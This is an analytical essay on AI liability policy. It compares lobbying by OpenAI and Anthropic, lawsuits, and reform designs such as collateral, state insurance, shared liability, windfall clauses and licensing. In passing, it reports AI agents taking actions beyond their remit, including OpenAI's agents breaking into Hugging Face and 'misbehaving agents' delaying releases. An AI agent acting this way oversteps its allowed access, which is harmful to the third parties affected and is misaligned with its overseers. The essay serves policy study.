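Lobbying shows which laws a company expects to matter. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI developers of the many AI bills in state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. A year later it was backing Illinois SB 3444, which would protect developers from some liability for catastrophes. Merchant (2026) reports in *OpenAI Lobbies For AI Liability Shield That Triggers Only After 100 Deaths* that the company testified for the bill in May, while defending itself against the families' suits.

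A developer would have no use for protection from liability if it expected a catastrophe to leave no courts, or expected to be too powerful to sue. But the courts and the victims' families would still be there after an accident that killed 100 people, and OpenAI evidently thinks it might have to pay damages for one.

But a company may lobby against liability even if it fears it only a little. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 billion award has an expected cost of $10 million a year, which would pay for many lobbyists. By comparison, the delay in the earlier safety-test example cost the developer $10 billion in expected winnings. A company could therefore lobby hard against damages and still ignore them when deciding how fast to go.

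Anthropic has taken a different position. In September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents but gives victims of a catastrophe no new right to damages. In Illinois it backed SB 3261, a rival to the bill OpenAI supported. Fortune (2026) reports that SB 3261 would require safety plans and incident reports, and would make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

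At least one leading developer has supported a law that extends liability. Anthropic had fairly little to lose by supporting it, because the company sells mainly to businesses and doesn't allow users under 18, while OpenAI has millions of teenage users. Anthropic has also tried to limit the power of the states. It drafted a federal bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) thinks the bill would have overridden so much state law that passing nothing might have been just as good.

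### Has any of this slowed frontier research?

There is no public sign that lawsuits or legal exposure have changed what AI companies do. Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down in September 2026 did not include lawsuits, and Parrack attributes OpenAI's delays that year to technical failures and misbehaving agents. The eight states complain that OpenAI has rushed from one model to the next without enough safety testing, even after a year of litigation.

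The record so far fits the argument that companies will spend money in response to liability but won't delay their work. Anthropic changed where it got its books and paid for its past conduct, and OpenAI and Character.AI changed who could use their chatbots and how. Each company could respond without letting a rival get ahead.

But this record is weak evidence that liability can't slow research, because the plaintiffs weren't trying to slow it. The authors sued over copying, and the families sued over a consumer product. Neither group asked a court to make a company pay for building a dangerous model too quickly. No company has had to choose between falling behind in the race and facing a large, likely damages award, so we can't tell which it would choose.

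The cases are also too few and too similar to support a general rule. They involve a handful of American companies, and the most important ones ended in settlements, so nobody knows what a jury would have awarded. The earlier studies could use oil drillers and chemical plants that the law didn't affect as a comparison, but there is no similar group of AI companies that no one could sue. And if a company quietly dropped a risky project on its lawyers' advice, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

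Iowa's October suit may provide a better test because it includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which Bernard and Hendrix connect to the Hugging Face break-in. That claim concerns how a company conducts its research as well as what it sells to the public. If Iowa wins damages large enough to matter to OpenAI, the company will have to decide whether to test its next agents more slowly or treat the payments as a cost of staying in the race.

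## Which forms of liability would still work on a company that expects to win everything?

An ordinary lawsuit can fail to deter a developer because the prize is worth more than the damages, the company can't pay them, or nobody is left to collect them. Fear of a disaster that would hit every rival may not restrain any of them either. Reformers have proposed several designs that go beyond an ordinary lawsuit, but each solves only some of these problems.

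| Design | The prize outweighs the damages | The company can't pay in full | Nobody can collect | A shared disaster restrains no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier liability for autonomous, general systems | No | No | No | Partly solved |
| Collateral lost on uncertified release | Often solved | Partly solved | Solved | Solved |
| Compulsory state insurance with a risk-based fee | Sometimes solved | Mostly solved | Solved | Solved |
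| Liability shared among rivals | No | Partly solved | No | Can get worse |
| A share of the winnings for the loser | Solved if the winner pays | No | No | Solved |
| Personal liability of executives | Solved for some executives | Partly solved | Solved only for penalties that come before a catastrophe | Partly solved |
| Loss of a license, or a ban on deployment | Solved if it comes in time | Solved | Solved if it comes in time | Solved for rivals under the same rule |

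### Heavier liability for autonomous, general systems

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants liability to steer companies away from AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the worst risks come from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes strict liability for such systems. Developers could claim a safe harbor, where only the negligence rule would apply, if a system lacked one of these properties or they could show it was controllable. A self-driving car would qualify because it is autonomous but narrow, and so would a capable general system that can't act on its own.

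Strict liability could work well for ordinary products. Suppose a company can sell a customer-service system that acts on its own or one that only drafts replies for employees. The autonomous version would earn $20 million more, but it has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 billion of harm. Strict liability adds $50 million to the company's expected damages from the autonomous version, so it sells the drafting version.

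At the frontier, though, the systems that carry the heaviest liability also offer the largest prize. Suppose a developer with $300 billion believes that an autonomous, general system would raise its chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by five percentage points. That increase is worth $50 billion. If the system has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that costs the developer everything it owns, the expected loss is only $3 billion. The chance of an accident would have to exceed one in six before the developer would do better to choose the safe harbor.

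Joint and several liability, one part of Aguirre's proposal, could still work on such a company. It would let victims collect the whole award from any company that shared responsibility for the harm. That might include a supplier, which bears some of the risk without getting much of the prize. Suppose a cloud company with $1 trillion in assets would make $6 billion by renting computing power to the developer. If a 1 percent chance of an accident puts everything it owns at risk, it expects to lose $10 billion and should refuse. If the developer first runs a test that halves the risk, the supplier expects to lose only $5 billion and can accept. The developer would then have to run the test however much it wanted to win, because it couldn't build the system without the computing power.

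Supplier liability would still work only if courts held the supplier responsible and the supplier had no large stake in the race. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out much of the world's computing power, and all three own shares in leading AI developers.

Aguirre would let judges order a company to stop training or running a dangerous system, in addition to awarding damages. He concedes that liability is "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risk to the public, but recommends it partly because it is quicker than regulation, since a legislature could clarify developers' liability without first writing detailed safety standards. Until regulation is in place, graded liability could do some good even if it had no effect on the leading developers, because most companies that sell AI products are not trying to win the race.

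### Collateral

Tan would have an independent custodian hold the money that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The developer gets the money back once the system has proved safe.

Collateral deters more than damages of the same size because the loss is certain. In the earlier safety-test example, where delay lowered a developer's chance of winning by one percentage point, the threat of losing $300 billion in a lawsuit deterred it from skipping the test only if the prize was less than $150 billion. If the developer has instead posted $300 billion as collateral and can't get a certificate without the test, skipping the test costs it the full $300 billion. That outweighs a one-percentage-point better chance at any prize below $30 trillion. For a $1 trillion prize, slightly more than $10 billion of collateral would be enough.

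Tan's worry that a leader might accept the loss in exchange for dominance applies when certification takes much longer. If waiting for a certificate lowered the developer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the collateral would have to exceed $200 billion to make it wait. If assessors didn't know how to certify such a system at all, a developer with a 50 percent chance of winning would give up that whole chance by waiting, so the collateral would have to exceed $500 billion. Collateral is therefore a good way to make companies take tests that exist, but a much weaker way to stop them from building something that nobody knows how to make safe.

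A company that plans to ignore the certificate could also ignore the demand for collateral, so the government would need to collect the money earlier, for instance when a large training run begins. "Deployment" would also have to include use inside the company, because a developer that keeps its best system for its own research might otherwise win the race without triggering the penalty.

Tan suggests either an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. In an ordinary catastrophe bond, outside investors put up the money in return for interest and lose it if the specified event happens. The developer would then lose little by skipping certification, unless investors had expected this and charged it more. A developer that skipped certification after putting its own money in escrow would lose that money.

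Collateral also costs careful companies money. If a developer could earn 10 percent a year on its money, locking up $30 billion would cost it $3 billion a year. Alphabet could easily absorb that, but a start-up might have to buy less computing power.

### Insurance from the state

No private insurer could cover the largest AI disasters, so Trout proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government insure them. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run, and the government would cover the damages from a disaster.

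Developers pay the fee before anything goes wrong, so nobody has to collect after a catastrophe. The fee can also reflect harm far larger than the developer's assets. In the earlier example, a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1,000 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 billion, and a developer with $300 billion could pay a fee of that size. A delay that halved the risk would cut the fee by $50 billion, which is more than the $10 billion the developer would lose by giving up one percentage point of its chance at a $1 trillion prize. Under punitive damages for near misses, which are limited to the developer's assets, the same delay would save it only $1.5 billion.

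The fee outweighs the prize only if the expected harm is large enough. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the fee would be $1 billion, and the developer would not wait just to halve it. The developer also would not wait in the case of the $1,000 trillion catastrophe if the government thought the chance was 1 in 100,000, because delay would then save only $5 billion.

So a lot depends on the risk estimate. Trout would get it by regularly surveying experts, including the developers themselves, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. This method pays people more when their answer is more common than the respondents as a group predicted. In theory, people then do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to do the same. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees, so Trout proposes making independent experts the great majority and perhaps ignoring a developer's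 answers when setting its own fee. But a developer whose answers affect only its rivals' fees would have a reason to exaggerate the risk. Trout recommends heavy fines for collusion and acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The American nuclear industry shows how the pricing can go wrong. The government agreed to cover nuclear operators for some of the damage from an accident, and charged each plant a fee proportional to its maximum power output. Trout points out that this can't have encouraged operators to take more care, except perhaps by building smaller plants. An operator that improved its training or maintenance paid the same fee as before.

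Trout's own design could repeat this mistake. It bases the fee on effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are. A developer that ran an extra month of tests would pay the same fee unless the experts also rated its precautions. Trout mentions individual fees but doesn't explain how experts would judge precautions they can't see. A fee on computation would at least discourage very large training runs, which negligence law rarely does.

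State insurance with a badly set fee could be worse than none. Insured developers no longer have to fear a ruinous lawsuit, and if the fee doesn't depend on how careful they are, they have little financial reason to take precautions. But Trout argues that governments already insure critical industries informally, because they can't credibly promise to let one collapse or to leave disaster victims without help. Developers currently pay nothing for that protection.

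Neither a company nor the government could pay for an existential catastrophe. That matters to the victims, but it doesn't weaken deterrence, because the developer has already paid the fee.

Trout would spend the money on safety research, using a formula that gives the largest subsidies to projects with many contributors. Under the standard version, a project that gets $1 million from each of four companies would end up with $16 million, while one that gets $4 million from a single company would receive no subsidy. This would give companies a reason to fund work that helps all of them, and better safety methods would also reduce the time a developer loses by being careful.

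### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that when an AI company causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the other frontier companies should cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability, and models it on the state funds through which American insurance companies pay the claims of an insurer that has failed. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

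Suppose four developers have $300 billion each, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a $600 billion accident. If liability isn't shared, a developer that causes an accident pays $300 billion and the other $300 billion goes unpaid. If its three rivals split the unpaid amount equally, each pays $100 billion and the victims are fully compensated. But the developer still loses only $300 billion, so it has no new reason to be careful. Its rivals are the ones with a new reason to prevent the accident, because together they expect to pay $3 billion for it.

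Friedman expects the rivals to act on that incentive. They could agree on safety practices and outside audits, or insure one another and charge risky members more, as many large American law firms do. They could also give away tools for detecting dangerous behavior in AI systems. A company has little reason to develop such tools now, because rivals can easily copy them. If it had to pay for its rivals' accidents, it would gain from sharing them. Sharing them would help even in a race, at least if the tools didn't also make the rivals faster.

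But a race gives the rivals mixed motives. If one of the four developers goes bankrupt, each survivor's chance of winning rises from 25 to 33 percent. For a $1 trillion prize, that is worth $83 billion, which offsets most of the $100 billion bill. The developer would also have reason to distrust rivals that urged it to slow down for safety, because they would gain from the delay.

Shared liability can even undo the effect of ordinary damages in Tan's model, where two players decide whether to go first. A $300 billion liability on the leader raised the value at which players deploy from $11.1 billion to $44.4 billion, because a player that held back didn't have to pay. If the follower also had to pay $300 billion when the leader's system failed, the damages would cancel out, just as the shared disaster did, and the figure would fall back to $11.1 billion. Friedman's proposal therefore works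 only if companies can make a rival safer in some way other than deploying first, such as by inspecting it, which Tan's players can't do.

Friedman also deals with the objection that companies will take more risks if others pay for the consequences. In the simplest version of his proposal, rivals pay nothing until the company responsible has run out of money, so it still loses everything first. But he worries that bankrupting a leading developer could interrupt its safety work or let a foreign competitor buy its assets and hire its staff. The law could instead make rivals contribute once damages passed a fixed amount. If that amount were $100 billion, the developer in the example would expect to lose $1 billion instead of $3 billion. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan that the company must repay.

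The proposal also depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely hold AI developers responsible, as Friedman acknowledges, their rivals will have little to fear. The proposal also can't help after a catastrophe that leaves no courts.

### Sharing the winnings

Every design so far makes recklessness more expensive, whereas a windfall clause, an agreement to share very large profits from AI, can reduce the reward for recklessness. Tan takes the idea from a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who wanted companies to commit extraordinary profits to the benefit of humanity. Tan wants the winner to share those profits with the loser instead.

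In a race, it matters who receives the share that the winner gives up. In the example from Tan's model, the two players deployed at $11.1 billion, although their combined expected gain was positive only above $233.3 billion. If the winner gives the loser about 48 percent of the value of a safe AGI, the players wait until $233.3 billion. If the winner gives the same share to charity, they deploy at about $21 billion, because the loser still gets nothing.

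Smaller shares for the loser raise the figure much less, to $22.2 billion with a 25 percent share and $55.6 billion with a 40 percent share. But sharing works much better when combined with liability. A 40 percent share and a $300 billion liability together raise the figure to $222.2 billion, almost as high as a 48 percent share does alone. The two effects multiply because sharing reduces what a player gains by going first, which leaves less for liability to outweigh.

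Sharing the winnings can also make ordinary damages effective again. In the safety-test example, a developer with $300 billion was willing to wait if coming first was worth at most $150 billion more than coming second. Suppose two companies are competing for $1 trillion. If the loser gets 42.5 percent, it receives $425 billion and the winner keeps $575 billion, a difference of $150 billion. A larger share for the loser would therefore be enough to make the developer run the test.

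But sharing alone doesn't make companies consider harm to anyone else. Even if Tan's two players split the winnings equally, each would still deploy once it expected to gain, at about $244 billion in the example. If people outside the race stood to lose $10 trillion, nobody should deploy below about $1.3 trillion. Some form of liability would have to make up that difference.

A windfall clause also works only if the winner keeps its promise. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could break it as easily as it could ignore a court, and a rival that expects this will race anyway. A share of the profits doesn't help much if the rival fears domination. The OpenAI founders who warned Musk about an AGI dictatorship would probably not have felt safer with 48 percent of the profits. Finally, competitors that agree to share profits look like a cartel. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust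 exemption for safety agreements under his own scheme, and a windfall clause between rivals would probably need one too.

### Executives

Criminal liability can send a company's executives to prison. Aguirre wants liability for the most dangerous systems to be "in some cases personal criminal", and expects companies to hold back from AGI when their leaders are at risk. The New England bankers whose marriages protected their property took more risks with their banks, which is some evidence that personal exposure matters.

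Personal damages would add almost nothing to what victims of a catastrophe could collect, so they are useful only as a deterrent, and a founder may weigh the risk much as the company does. In the earlier comparison of two paths to AGI, the fast one added 10 percentage points to the chance of winning and 4 to the chance of causing harm. A founder who could lose $10 billion would prefer the fast path if winning brought them more than $4 billion, and many founders would gain far more than that. Most of their wealth is also in company shares, which an accident would make worthless even without a personal lawsuit.

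A salaried executive with $5 million in savings, by contrast, would need to gain more than $2 million from winning to accept the same risk. Personal liability would therefore work best if a company couldn't release a system without the signature of a senior employee who owned none of its shares. The law would also have to stop the company from paying that employee's damages or buying them insurance, as companies commonly do for their directors.

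Prison is harder to put a dollar value on, and a founder can't pay someone else to serve the sentence. But criminal law usually requires proof that a person knew or should have known better, which would be difficult after an accident nobody understood. It would be easier to punish executives for something they do beforehand, such as hiding test results from an evaluator or releasing a system without approval. A prosecutor wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe or prove what caused it.

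Harsh penalties could also leave the wrong people in charge. Cautious executives might resign rather than risk prison, while those certain that nothing could go wrong would stay.

### Taking away the prize

It is hard for damages to outweigh a huge prize because they don't grow with it. A government can take away the prize by withdrawing a developer's license or banning it from deploying its system.

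In the comparison of the two paths, the fast one gave the developer a 40 percent chance of winning and the careful one 30 percent. Suppose a regulator disqualifies developers it catches on the fast path. If it catches them a quarter of the time, the fast path's chance of winning also falls to 30 percent, which removes its advantage whether the prize is $1 billion or $100 trillion. Less enforcement is enough to remove a smaller advantage. If skipping a test raises a developer's chance of winning from 49 to 50 percent, a chance of disqualification above 2 percent is enough to make it run the test.

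The punishment can be temporary. If each month of delay lowers a developer's chance of winning by one percentage point, a three-month suspension costs it an expected $30 billion when the prize is $1 trillion and $300 billion when the prize is $10 trillion. A suspension would also penalize a start-up that couldn't pay a large fine.

These sanctions have to come before the race is over, because a company that has already gained a decisive strategic advantage could keep running its system without a license. The regulator must be able to see what companies do with systems they haven't released and be willing to act against a national champion. A president who thinks that whoever wins AI wins everything may not allow the regulator to act.

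Aguirre wants some of the enforcement built into hardware. Security features in the chips used in AI data centers could stop them after a set amount of computation unless they received new permission. A regulator could then shut down a model by withholding that permission, without having to win a lawsuit. He would also cap each model at 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second when running. He thinks a government could check compliance with the help of a handful of firms, because only a few make the necessary chips.

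Aguirre acknowledges that such limits would weaken as hardware became cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Chips without locks would also remain a problem. But if the locks held, this would be one of the few penalties a company couldn't escape by being rich, going bankrupt or winning the race.

### Domestic and foreign rivals

If every company has to wait for the same test, none of them falls behind the others. Suppose four American developers and one foreign developer have equal chances of winning a $1 trillion prize, and a developer that waits a month loses one percentage point of its chance to each rival that doesn't wait. A developer that waits alone loses four points, worth $40 billion. If American law makes all four American developers wait, each loses one point, worth $10 billion, to the foreign developer. If the foreign developer waits too, all five keep their original chances.

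This protection comes from requiring every company to accept the delay. Under a common liability law, each company still decides whether to run the test, and one that does can fall behind those that don't. The law protects careful companies only if the expected damages are large enough to make their rivals careful too. Certification, a license condition or a required test removes the uncertainty about whether rivals will run the test.

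Even a rule that applies to every company can favor some over others. Friedman's formula could charge a large, careful developer more than a small, reckless one, because it uses computing power and revenue as signs of risk. A certificate does better if a well-prepared company can get it sooner, because being careful then saves time.

Foreign rivals limit what any national law can achieve, since an American regulator can't take away a license that a foreign developer never needed. But the American government can make certification a condition of selling to American customers. That gives it some control over foreign companies racing for market share, though almost none over a state racing for military power. Aguirre relies on an agreement between governments to restrain states, starting with China and the United States each deciding that it doesn't want to build superintelligence.

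### What lawmakers are proposing

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US House of Representatives, combines several of these tools. Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican) and Don Beyer (Democrat) released an outline on November 19, 2026. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions civil penalties, emergency power to stop dangerous models and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. The sponsors published draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. As of December 4, it was still a discussion draft.

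Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is an example of such harm. This rule would help victims because a developer could no longer defend itself by saying that nobody told the system to do it. But it would not by itself give the developer more assets to pay damages with, or make the damages larger than what the developer expects to gain by winning.

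The draft's other provisions would do more to restrain a company that expects to win everything. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government's AI testing center, CAISI, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep humans in charge of AI research. These limits would apply to all the leading American developers, so none would fall behind the others by obeying them.

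Hashim and colleagues see timing as the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months. In September, Amodei warned about what a swarm of agents might do within six to twelve months.

In October, Representative Lori Trahan put forward a separate liability proposal, the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The European Union withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the recent incidents with AI agents. Part of the European debate is about who should pay when a system causes harm during testing, before it goes on sale.

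### Approval or damages?

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further than any liability law by requiring approval before a company could release an advanced model. For the largest risks, approval has clear advantages over damages because it doesn't depend on the company's wealth or on courts surviving the catastrophe. A developer that wrongly believes the risk is zero would ignore a possible $10 trillion award, but it would still need permission to release the model. Provided that the company obeys, a refusal is also just as effective when the prize for winning the race is larger.

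The usual reply is that regulators know too little to decide well. Friedman argues that AI companies have more expertise and money than the officials overseeing them, and that rules fall out of date quickly. For example, a rule that applies only to models above a certain size may not cover a smaller one that can do something dangerous. A company that must pay for accidents can use everything it knows to prevent them, without waiting for an official to understand the problem.

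That is a strong argument for liability when a company can pay for the harm and the prize is moderate. But a company uses its knowledge to prevent accidents only if it gains by doing so. A developer that expects to win $1 trillion and can lose only a fraction of that may use the same knowledge to go faster. Regulators can also learn some of what the company knows. Evaluators working inside the company would see its tests, and Trout's survey would pay the company's experts for honest estimates.

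Even a well-informed regulator will miss some dangers, so it matters whether approval protects a company from lawsuits. Aguirre suggests that obeying the rules could eventually become a safe harbor from strict liability. Suppose a developer knows about a flaw that the regulator missed, and could fix it for $2 million. The repair is worth making if it saves the developer $5 million in expected damages, but it saves nothing if approval protects the developer completely. A law that requires approval should therefore keep developers liable for flaws that they knew about and didn't report.
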